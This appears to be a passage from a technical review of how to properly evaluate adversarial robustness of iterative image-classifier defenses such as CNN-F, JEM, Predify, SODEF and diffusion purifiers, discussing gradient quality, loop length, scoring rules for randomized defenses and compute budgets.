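Other versions of CNN-F show the problem more clearly. In one, the generative network reconstructs features from an earlier part of the classifier. With averaged scores, this version kept 67.44% accuracy against end-to-end PGD, which uses the full loop, and only 64.85% against adversarial images made on the ordinary network, without the loop. First-pass PGD was the strongest of the three attacks, reducing accuracy to 45.61%.

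A tester who relies on end-to-end accuracy can choose a worse network. Huang, Gornet and colleagues suggest preferring models with high end-to-end accuracy when the attacker can't see the internal iterations. Giving clean pictures ten times as much weight in training raises that accuracy from 55.02% to 68.76% for averaged scores, but lowers accuracy under the first-pass attack from 48.72% to 44.60%. A white-box attacker can always read the first output, so the change makes the network about four points less accurate against that attacker.

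The paper doesn't state how many feedback iterations the networks ran in these tests. In training, they used one on Fashion-MNIST and two on CIFAR-10, but an appendix lists the same CIFAR-10 results under a heading that gives one training iteration.

In a separate experiment, a CNN-F trained for five iterations on Fashion-MNIST, without adversarial training, recovered the correct labels of attacked images as the feedback ran. The reported attack targeted the first pass, not the later outputs, because that attack was the stronger one. Accuracy would therefore rise over the iterations even if the feedback only made the later outputs differ from the first.

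### Refining the picture by sampling

*Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) uses an ordinary classifier's scores to judge how natural a picture looks. Up to a constant, the logarithm of a picture's probability density is $\log\sum_k \exp F_k(x)$, so a picture that gets a high score for any class counts as likely. The resulting model is called JEM. Before it assigns a label, JEM can take a few noisy steps towards likelier pictures:

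$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\,\nabla_x \log\sum_k \exp F_k(x_t) + \sigma\varepsilon_t .$$

The hope is that an attacked picture is unlikely and that a few steps will move it back to a more likely one with the right label. The loop uses the input picture only as its starting point $x_0$.

In the main experiment, PGD differentiated through all the refinement steps the defense ran (0, 1 or 10), averaging over five runs of the sampler. Robustness rose with the number of steps. Two attacks that use no gradients did worse than PGD, which is evidence against severe gradient obfuscation. But the test of whether five runs were enough used only one refinement step. More steps involve more random draws, so some of the apparent gain at ten steps could come from a noisier gradient.

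This test was already stricter than Du and Mordatch's test of an earlier energy-based classifier, because they had not given their attacker gradients through the refinement. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* reran the attack with those gradients and ten steps, and found that Du and Mordatch's model was still quite robust to large perturbations, though its accuracy on clean pictures was uncompetitive.

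In a separate test, PGD generated adversarial images against JEM with no refinement, and the same images then went through 1 or 10 refinement steps. The attacks carried over poorly because refinement returned many of the images to the correct class.

However, these attacks were probably easy to undo. PGD searched for the smallest perturbation that would change each label, so the pictures ended up just across the boundary between two classes, where a small change can bring them back. An attacker with a fixed perturbation bound would use all of it to push the picture further across. The experiment shows that refinement can correct minimal attacks, but not whether it can correct full-strength attacks on the unrefined classifier.

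### Feedback that keeps rereading the picture

Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues (2021), in *Predify*, added feedback to two classifiers already trained on ImageNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0. The design comes from predictive coding, a theory in which each level of the brain predicts the activity of the level below and uses the errors to correct itself. Write $e_n(t)$ for the state of layer $n$ at timestep $t$, $W_n$ for the layer's ordinary computation, $d_n$ for the reconstruction that the layer above sends down, and $r_{n-1}$ for the error in reconstructing the layer below. Then

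$$e_n(t+1) = \beta\,W_n e_{n-1}(t+1) + \lambda\,d_n(t) + (1-\beta-\lambda)\,e_n(t) - \alpha\nabla r_{n-1}(t).$$

The attack experiments used $\beta = 0.8$, $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$. At timestep 0 the network is exactly the original classifier, so an attack on the first pass is an attack on the static model.

In Predify, the image is a fixed input, $e_0$, which the first layer receives again at every timestep. Without the error-correction term, that layer settles at about 89% ordinary features and 11% reconstruction, however long the loop runs. In CNN-F, by contrast, the share of the original features keeps falling by a tenth of its current value per iteration, to 35% after ten. A perturbation that fools Predify's first pass also enters every later pass, so there is good reason to expect the attack to carry over to the full loop.

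Choksi and colleagues took 1,000 pictures that the network labelled correctly at every timestep and tried to push each towards a chosen wrong label. They used an iterated signed-gradient attack on both networks. On EfficientNetB0 they also ran a PGD attack that bounds the perturbation's overall length, and HopSkipJump, which uses only the predicted labels. Success rates tended to fall over the timesteps, with some reversals, but attacks on later timesteps needed only slightly larger perturbations. Choksi and colleagues say the networks remain far from the best defenses.

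The paper doesn't report how many timesteps the gradient passed through, which affects how to interpret the falling success rate. If the researchers made the adversarial images once at timestep 0 and then ran the loop, the fall measures how badly a first-pass attack carries over. If they attacked each timestep afresh, it could mean that the later outputs are more robust or that their gradients are worse. They write that each image kept the same target label for all timesteps, which suggests fresh attacks. HopSkipJump doesn't depend on gradients and could have settled the question, but they ran it on only 100 images.

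Ganjidoost and Orchard (2024), in *How Predictive Coding Rescues Feed-Forward Networks on Adversarial Attacks*, report that predictive coding corrects attacked pictures of handwritten digits. The attacks targeted the ordinary networks, so this too tests whether attacks carry over from a static model. An attacker who includes the feedback might do better.

### Nine defenses that optimize at test time

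Croce and colleagues' case studies of nine defenses allow a more systematic comparison. Most of these defenses optimize either the input image or the network's internal values. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation bound of 2/255 for closed-loop control and 8/255 for the rest.

| Defense | Static model alone | Defense, pictures made on static model | Defense, attacked directly | Gradient in direct attack |
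|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | 53.9% | 52.2% | – | – |
| Anti-adversaries | 63.7% | 63.7% | 66.6% | None (RayS) |
| HD | 63.0% | 65.9% | 61.1% | BPDA |
| Self-supervised reversal | 59.4% | 63.9% | 58.4% | BPDA |
| AID-purifier | 49.3% | 56.0% | 43.8% | BPDA |
| Closed-loop control | 0.0% | 34.5% | 5.6% | BPDA |
| SOAP | 0.0% | 54.5% | 3.7% | BPDA |
| ATLD+ | 7.7% | – | 12.6% | Through its one step |
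| ADP | 0.0% | – | 33.7% | Through its ten steps |

Images made to fool the static model also fooled SODEF and anti-adversaries. This was almost inevitable for anti-adversaries, because the defense takes two gradient steps that make the classifier more confident in the label it has already chosen and almost never change that label. The original evaluation reported 79.2% robust accuracy, which Croce and colleagues attribute to the inflated confidence, since it flattens the loss that many attacks try to increase.

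When the loop can change the label, attacks on the static model do much worse than attacks on the full loop. The fairest comparison is for closed-loop control, which adjusts the network's internal activations in five iterations. A 20-update PGD attack left accuracy at 34.5% when it ignored the defense and 9.5% when it took the gradient of the final pass with those adjustments held fixed. A stronger version of PGD lowered accuracy to 5.6%. The gap for SOAP looks twice as large, but its attacks are less comparable because the static-model attack was FGSM, which takes a single signed step, while the direct attack made 1,000 updates.

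The direct attack on SOAP also used intermediate states. SOAP purifies an image over several steps, and Croce and colleagues averaged the gradients at all the partly purified images to push each one towards a wrong label. They say the averaging made the attack more effective, but they give no figure for the attack without it.

HD changes each picture in 20 steps that raise the loss for all classes together. To save time, Croce and colleagues ran only five of those steps in their attack and skipped their derivative. On three static models, attack pictures made without HD left the defense 3 to 9 points more accurate than the static model alone. Attack pictures made with five steps left it at most one point more accurate, and in one case two points less accurate, so five steps were enough to remove nearly all of HD's apparent benefit. HD can change each pixel value by at most 8 levels in either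 direction, and each step is 4 levels long. Five steps can therefore cross the whole allowed range, and they probably make most of the change that all 20 would make.

Attacks on the static model failed partly because of the attack software. By default, AutoAttack returns the original picture when it can't fool the static model. The static models of several defenses were already robust, so most of the pictures it returned for them were clean. When Croce and colleagues instead used pictures that raised the loss as far as possible, SODEF's accuracy fell from 60.9% to 52.2%, and that of self-supervised reversal fell from 67.0% to 63.9%. An attack that only just fools the first pass, or that returns the original picture when it fails, is a poor test of whether first-pass attacks carry over.

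Attacking only the static model can make AID-purifier look much more robust than it is. The defence changes a picture over about ten steps so that it looks less adversarial to a separate network. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the static model alone had 10.5% accuracy under attack at a bound of 12/255. Adding AID-purifier raised accuracy to 62.0% on adversarial pictures made against the static model, but accuracy was only 29.1% when the defence was attacked directly, and 25.0% when that attack had more updates and restarts. The purifier still seemed to help, though Croce and colleagues could get more than 40% from ordinary adversarial training.

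In five of the nine cases the direct attack used BPDA, so the true accuracies may be even lower. ADP's accuracy was 69.71% in its original evaluation, which also used BPDA, but 33.7% when Croce and colleagues differentiated through its ten steps. Lee and Kim found a larger gap for DISCO, a purifier that doesn't use diffusion. Its accuracy was 47.18% under BPDA and 0% under direct gradients.

Adversarial images made on ATLD+'s static model fooled the full defense less often than images made on a different, adversarially trained network, which suggested that the static model's gradients were obfuscated. The defense adds only one differentiable step, so Croce and colleagues attacked through that step and lowered robust accuracy from the reported 65.07% to 12.6%.

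### SODEF: a bad gradient through the loop can be worse than none

SODEF, a neural ODE defense with stable equilibrium points, works on the features computed by a trained classifier. Lee and Kim report that the classifier alone has 53.69% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. With SODEF added, robust accuracy is 57.76% when the attack uses adjoint gradients and 49.28% when it uses full backpropagation.

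The adjoint result suggests that the ODE adds four points, but backpropagation shows that it loses more than four. The 57.76% and 53.69% match the figures in SODEF's original evaluation, so a reader of that evaluation would have wrongly concluded that the defense was worth using.

Croce and colleagues got 52.2% from pictures made on the static model, which is between the two results for SODEF. Ignoring the ODE therefore gave a better attack than differentiating through it inaccurately, but a worse one than differentiating through it properly. The advantage of differentiating properly is less certain, because it is about three points and the static-model result comes from 1,000 pictures, which gives a standard error of 1.6 points.

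A larger version of SODEF gave a similar result. The static model had 66.56% robust accuracy and the defense reportedly had 71.28%, but adversarial images made on the static model lowered the defense's accuracy to 65.02%. Also running AutoAttack on the full defense, and counting an image as broken if either attack succeeded, lowered it by less than another point, to 64.20%.

CNN-F may be another case where attacking the first pass works better than attacking the full loop end to end. But the end-to-end attack's gradients are probably bad, and nobody has shown how well it would work with good ones.

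### Looped vision models in 2026

Looped transformers have brought these questions back. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) cites a finding by Olszowiec and colleagues that vision transformers with a shared, repeated block are more robust than those with separate layers. Its summary doesn't specify the attack or how many loops the attacker differentiated through, so the finding is hard to weigh.

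*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* also reports its own tests, in which random noise disturbed the models' internal state. Models that reread the prompt at every iteration were unaffected, while models that read it once and carried the state forward broke down under strong noise. Rereading replaces a disturbed state with fresh input, but an adversarial attack changes the input itself, so each rereading brings the perturbation back. The tests therefore don't show that a classifier that rereads its image would resist such an attack.

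The effect of an attack can also persist in the carried state after the input is clean again. *ARB4WM* (2026) tested agents that control a body from video and update an internal state with every frame. Attacking every second frame still did substantial damage, so one clean frame was not enough for the state to recover. These agents receive a new frame at each step, whereas the classifiers above process the same image repeatedly.

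Users of looped transformers can also choose the number of iterations after training. *LoopSight* (2026) describes a looped vision transformer for ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual grid puzzles. After adapting to each puzzle, the model solved 57.9% of them with 4 loops, 66.1% with 8 and 68.0% with 28. Even without an attack, at least a tenth of the puzzles therefore had different outcomes at 4 and 28 loops. A robustness figure for such a model would need to be reported with both the attacker's and the defender's loop counts.

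## How to tell whether a shortened attack has missed a weakness

When a longer gradient gives a stronger attack, the extra iterations may not be the reason. Kassis and colleagues' exact attack on GDMP left robust accuracy about five points lower than Lee and Kim's coarser loop did, but the two attacks also differed in their updates, runs per gradient, optimizer and treatment of the guidance, so we can't tell from the gap how much the extra denoising steps contributed. Li and colleagues matched the updates and runs in their comparison on DiffPure, but they may not have used the same pictures.

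Testers of randomized defenses also have to decide what counts as a successful attack, and that choice alone can change robust accuracy by 20 points.

### Three ways to score the same picture

A randomized defense may label an attacked picture correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Under single-run scoring, the tester purifies the finished picture once and records the label. Under worst-of-several scoring, the tester purifies it several times and counts the attack as successful if any run gives a wrong label. Under majority vote, the defender purifies it several times and returns the most common label, which changes the defense as well as the score.

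The table shows how likely a picture is to count as robust under each rule, assuming the runs are independent and a tied vote goes to the correct label.

| Chance of a wrong label per run | Single run | Worst of ten | Majority of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 35% | over 99% |
| 30% | 70% | 3% | 95% |
| 60% | 40% | under 1% | 37% |

Wang, Fu and colleagues reported both the average accuracy over ten runs, which estimates single-run accuracy, and the worst of ten. Without an attack, DiffPure averaged 90.98%, and its worst of ten was 76.56%. Under PGD, these figures fell to 52.73% and 31.05%.

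The rule also affects how much better one attack looks than another. In the same tests, PGD through the purifier beat BPDA by 18 points on the average score but by less than six on the worst of ten. Kassis and colleagues found that exact gradients beat BPDA on DiffPure by 16 points on the worst of ten and by 33 under majority vote. A reader therefore can't compare results scored under different rules, even by subtracting a fixed number of points.

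Wang, Fu and colleagues argue for scoring each picture by the worst of several runs, because an attacker may be able to submit the same picture many times, for example to log in. A picture that fails one run in ten will usually pass a single test, but it has only a 35% chance of surviving ten attempts. The researchers also prove that no unbiased estimate of the chance of surviving $M$ attempts exists unless the tester makes at least $M$ runs. If $p$ is the chance of a wrong label, the quantity to estimate is $(1-p)^M$, which is a polynomial of degree $M$. The expected value of any score from $N$ runs is a polynomial in $p$ of degree at most $N$, so it can't equal $(1-p)^M$ for every $p$ when $N$ is less than $M$.

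Worst-of-several scoring can also make useless updates look effective. Kassis and colleagues purify the picture ten times after every update and stop at the first success, so an attack with 100 updates gets up to 1,000 chances. If each run had a 0.5% chance of giving a wrong label whatever the attacker did, ten runs would all give the right label 95% of the time, but 1,000 runs would do so less than 1% of the time.

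With the larger classifier, DiffPure's reported accuracy was 35.16% for a single run, 17.19% for the worst of ten and 39.45% for a majority of ten. The single-run figure may be mislabelled, because it matches the result of another test on the same classifier, in which the attack succeeded if any of 20 purifications was misclassified. The GDMP figures for the two tests match as well. With 128 votes instead of ten, DiffPure's accuracy rose to 47.72%, even though the attacker also averaged 128 runs per gradient. Majority-vote results therefore need to be reported with the number of votes.

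### A test that changes only the loop length

A tester can check whether a shortened attack has missed a weakness by changing only the number of iterations in the gradient, while keeping the defense, the pictures and the scoring rule fixed. For a 100-step purifier, this could mean attacks through coarser loops of 5, 10, 20 and 50 steps, with the same number of updates and the same number of runs per update. Loops that stop early need a separate series, because a five-step early-stopped loop omits different things from a five-step coarser loop. The defense always runs all 100 steps, because shortening it too might change its real robustness along with the quality of the attack.

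The attack also needs separate tuning for each loop length. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) warn in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that attacks with default settings may fail on a new defense, because their designers tuned those settings on older ones. They also advise doubling the number of attack updates to see whether the attack gets stronger. A step size that suits a five-step loop may be too large for the noisier gradients through 100 steps, and using the same step size for both could then make the 100-step gradient look worse than it is.

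Fixing the random draws reduces random variation in the comparison. Croce and colleagues suggest this as an alternative to EOT. If the attacker and the defender use the same draws, the loop is deterministic and one run gives its gradient. With DDIM, all the randomness enters when the purifier first adds noise, so a short loop and a long one can use exactly the same noise. With a solver that adds noise at every step, the tester can build the noise for each large step by summing the noise of the small steps it replaces.

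However, accuracy with fixed draws differs from the defense's ordinary robust accuracy. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, attacked a DDPM purifier and found 71.9% robust accuracy under PGD, 59.3% with EOT and 23.7% with fixed draws. They attribute the difference to gradient masking, meaning that randomness kept the attacker from finding good directions. Some of the difference is probably real protection, because even with perfect gradients, it is easier to find a perturbation that works for one known set of draws than one that works for unpredictable draws. Fixed draws are therefore useful for comparing loop lengths, but the final score should use fresh ones.

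The tester can also compare each short gradient with the exact one on a subset of pictures. A useful measure is the share of the exact gradient's total absolute value that falls on pixels where the two gradients have the same sign. If this share is above half, a small signed step along the short gradient still raises the loss. The tester should repeat the comparison at several points along the attack, because a gradient that is accurate at the clean picture may not stay accurate. If the draws are not fixed, two independent estimates of the exact gradient will also disagree on some signs, and the tester needs to know how often before attributing disagreements to the short loop. An exact gradient averaged over 128 runs takes 12,800 forward evaluations of the network, so checking ten points on each of 50 pictures takes 6.4 million, as many as a full exact attack on 16 pictures.

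### Scoring every attack on every state

The next step is to test each finished picture on both the full loop and the short loop used to make it. If the picture fools only the short loop, the attack worked but its result didn't carry over to the full loop. If it doesn't fool the short loop, the attack may have had too few updates, noisy gradients or a bad loss, or the defense may be robust.

For a DEQ or a feedback network, the tester can read a label after every iteration with little extra computation, because the full loop already computes those states. This shows whether an attack on one state leaves the labels from the others correct. A purifier's intermediate images are too noisy for its classifier, so the tester can read labels only after complete passes, such as each of GDMP's four rounds.

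The tester should then count a picture as broken if an attack of any length breaks it. Croce and colleagues did something similar for HD, the defense that changes a picture in 20 steps, by combining attacks on the static model with attacks through five of HD's steps. On three static models, the combination lowered robust accuracy by 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6 points compared with the five-step attack alone, so the attacks on the static model broke very few pictures that the five-step attack missed.

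With a randomized defense, combining attacks also gives the attacker more draws. Five attacks, each scored on the worst of ten runs, give the attacker 50 chances to break a picture. To avoid counting lucky draws, the tester can use one set of draws to choose the most damaging version of each picture and a fresh set to score it. Carlini and colleagues' checklist includes an attack with random noise of the permitted size, which is a good control. If random noise breaks nearly as many pictures over the same number of runs, the attacks have achieved little.

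Finally, the tester needs attacks that don't use gradients. Carlini and colleagues recommend at least one gradient-free attack and one that sees only the predicted label, and Croce and colleagues suggest Square Attack and RayS. Square Attack exposed the unconverged DEQ that had looked almost perfectly robust under its standard gradient. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) broke another defense, Sabre, by fixing one line of code. It reports that Sabre's designers had left out gradient-free attacks because they considered them outside their threat model.

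Query-based attacks take a lot of computation against a long loop. On a 100-step purifier, Square Attack's 5,000 queries take 500,000 network evaluations per picture, and the 10,000 RayS queries that Croce and colleagues used on one defense would take a million. If the predicted label varies randomly between runs, each query may also need several runs. A tester may only have enough compute to run these attacks on a subset of the pictures.

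### Reading the results

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy stops falling well before the attack's loop is as long as the defender's | The shorter loop is long enough for this attack |
| Accuracy is still falling at the longest affordable loop | The reported robust accuracy is too high |
| The attack breaks its own short loop but not the full one | The short loop differs too much from the defense |
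| Accuracy rises as the attack's loop gets longer | The longer gradients are noisier or numerically worse |
| Combining loop lengths breaks many more pictures than any one length | Different lengths find different weaknesses |
| A query-based attack beats every gradient attack | The gradients are misleading at every length |

The first row is the most likely to mislead. If every attack in the series has the same flaw, accuracy can level off far above its true value. The original attack on MimicDiffusion lacked the only gradient path back to the pixels, so a longer loop would not have helped. The tester can catch this kind of mistake by fixing the random draws, moving the picture very slightly along the computed gradient, and checking whether the loss changes by the predicted amount. This check takes two runs of the loop and would probably have caught the coding error in DiffHammer too.

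Detecting small differences between loop lengths requires a paired comparison, in which both attacks are tested on the same pictures. If two attacks disagree on 10% of 512 shared pictures, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 1.4 points. With separate samples of that size and accuracies near 50%, the standard error would be about 3.1 points, which is too large to detect the three-to-five-point effects in many of the purifier comparisons.

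### What a shorter loop saves

An attack with 200 updates and 20 runs per update makes 4,000 passes through the loop for each picture. That takes 400,000 forward evaluations of the network at 100 iterations per pass, or 40,000 at 10. The backward pass takes roughly as much computation as the forward pass, since the attacker needs gradients for the picture but not for the weights. Checkpointing repeats the forward evaluations, so the 100-iteration attack takes as much computation as about 1.2 million of them. If the 10-iteration attack fits in memory without checkpointing, its total is about 80,000, so the saving may be closer to fifteenfold than tenfold.

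Frequent scoring on the full loop can use up the computation saved by attacking a shorter one. Ten full-loop purifications after each of 200 updates add 200,000 evaluations, more than the whole ten-step attack uses. An exact attack needs no extra evaluations for scoring because, as Wang, Fu and colleagues point out, the runs that score one update also supply the gradients for the next. A tester using a short loop should therefore score only the finished pictures or check progress occasionally.

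With the 400,000 forward evaluations that the long attack uses, the ten-step attack could make 2,000 updates instead of 200, or average 200 runs per update instead of 20. Making more updates and averaging more runs are partly interchangeable. If the noise in one run's gradient at some pixel is ten times the true value, one run gives the right sign 54% of the time and an average of 20 runs gives it 67% of the time. At Lee and Kim's step size, a pixel can cross its whole allowed range in about nine steps, so a few wrong signs near the end can change where it finishes. In a simple model where the true gradient stays constant, the pixel finishes on the correct side of its starting value 69% of the time with one run per update and 97% of the time with 20. Single-run updates would work about as well as 20-run updates if the attacker made them 20 times smaller and took 20 times as many.

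*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) recommends averaging gradients over several queries rather than averaging the results of several failed attacks. Adding runs can also take less time than adding updates, because a graphics processor can do runs in parallel, while updates must be done one after another. On CIFAR-10, Kassis and colleagues needed about 17 seconds for a gradient through DiffPure with either one run or ten, and 53 seconds with 128. At those speeds, 200 updates with ten runs each take as long as about 64 updates with 128 runs each. On ImageNet, where one run took 16 seconds and eight took 75, parallel runs saved much less.

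Once an attack uses enough computation, how it is divided between updates and runs per update may not matter much. Croce and colleagues attacked ADP with 10 updates of 200 runs each and got 33.7% robust accuracy, while Lee and Kim got 33.48% with their standard attack of 200 updates of 20 runs. On DiffPure, Li and colleagues saw no clear gain from doubling either the 200 updates or the 20 runs. In DiffHammer's attack on DiffPure, going from 10 runs to 20 lowered average accuracy by 1.4 points. In Lee and Kim's attack on the same defense, going from 10 denoising steps to 20 lowered accuracy by 3.3 points, and going from 4 to 10 lowered it by almost 13. These results come from different attacks, and the smaller gaps could be noise, but they suggest that an attack with 10 denoising steps and 200 updates of 20 runs should use any extra computation for more denoising steps.

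An exact gradient isn't always the better use of compute. On DiffPure with the smaller classifier, the exact attack by Kassis and colleagues used up to 128,000 forward evaluations per image, over only ten updates, and did about a point worse than Lee and Kim's attack, which used 80,000.

After that, varying the attack probably helps more than further averaging, which can't correct a short loop's bias. Carlini and colleagues warn that many nearly identical attacks add little, and this applies to several versions of PGD that all use the same ten-step gradient. Together, attacks through 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps take 300,000 forward evaluations per picture, fewer than one exact attack takes. A tester could also run the ten-step attack on 500 pictures and the exact attack on 50 of them, with each set of attacks taking about 20 million evaluations.

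### Saving work inside each update

Hou, Gao and Liu (2026), in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, save computation without shortening the classifier. PGD usually changes a picture only slightly at each update, so many layers receive nearly the same input as before. If a layer's input is $a_t$ at update $t$, their attack recomputes the layer only when

$$\frac{\|a_t - a_{t-1}\|}{\|a_t\|} \ge \rho,$$

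and otherwise reuses its previous output. A higher threshold $\rho$ saves more work and makes the attack less accurate. Reusing an output would normally block the gradient, because the stored value doesn't depend on the new picture. They therefore pass the gradient back through the layer as if it had just run.

On three image datasets with ResNet-18, Hou and colleagues found that this attack was stronger than PGD and two related attacks that saved the same amount of computation by making fewer updates. The advantage was largest when computation was most limited. They also prove that the best layer-by-layer schedule is at least as good as the best schedule that stops early, because stopping early is one of the possible layer-by-layer schedules. The proof doesn't show that a fixed threshold finds a good schedule. They measure computation as the share of layer computations that the attack carries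 out in full. The backward pass still goes through every layer, so the attack probably saves less time than this measure suggests.

They also used the method to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training, and claim comparable results with 30% of it. But in their own figures, robust accuracy was 43.66% with 28% of the computation, compared with 48.75% for standard training. It reached 47.45% with 44% of the computation and matched standard training with 56%.

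Hou and colleagues tested their method only on ordinary feed-forward image classifiers and graph networks, so it is unknown how well it works on defenses that loop. On DiffPure, fresh noise at every update would leave little to reuse. Liu and Wei estimated that random draws cause about 170 times as much variance in the purified picture as small changes to the input do. Fixing the draws would solve that, but the attacker would then have to store every layer's output at every iteration, which brings back the memory problem that led attackers to shorten the loop. A DEQ may be a better candidate because it has no random draws and the solver could start each update from the previous fixed point, which should be close to the new one if the picture has barely changed.
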